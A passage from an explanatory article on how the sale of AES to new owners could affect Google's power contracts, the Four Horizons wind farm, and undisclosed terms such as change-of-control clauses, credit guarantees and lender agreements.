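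The sale probably makes Four Horizons' delivery slightly more secure. The wind farm was already under construction, and the owners would lose a great deal by abandoning it. The change of owner matters more for projects AES hasn't started, such as Crescent or any future batteries. It also matters for the energy management agreement, because Google will rely on AES's staff and trading skill for years. Ricardo Falú replaced Gluski as chief executive in December, but Gluski stayed on as chairman.

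### Contract terms that are not public

Contracts this long often have a change-of-control clause, which can let the customer object or cancel if the supplier gets a new owner. Neither company has said whether Google had such a right or whether AES needed Google's consent for the sale. Google had time to ask for this protection, because the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that GIP was in advanced talks to buy AES, five months before AES and Google announced the Wilbarger deal.

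A sale of the wind farm alone could fall under different contract terms. Power buyers often require any new owner to have enough money and experience, and some negotiate the right to make the first offer for the plant. That right would be useful to Google because Intersect could run the plants.

It is also unknown how large any guarantee from AES is, or what happens if AES's credit rating falls. Many contracts require the supplier to provide cash or a bank guarantee after a downgrade. The buyers expect AES to keep an investment-grade rating, but Google may have no way to enforce that intention.

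Lenders usually want their own agreement with the customer too. If the project company defaulted, such an agreement would let them take over the wind farm or find a new operator, while Google kept buying the power at the contract price.
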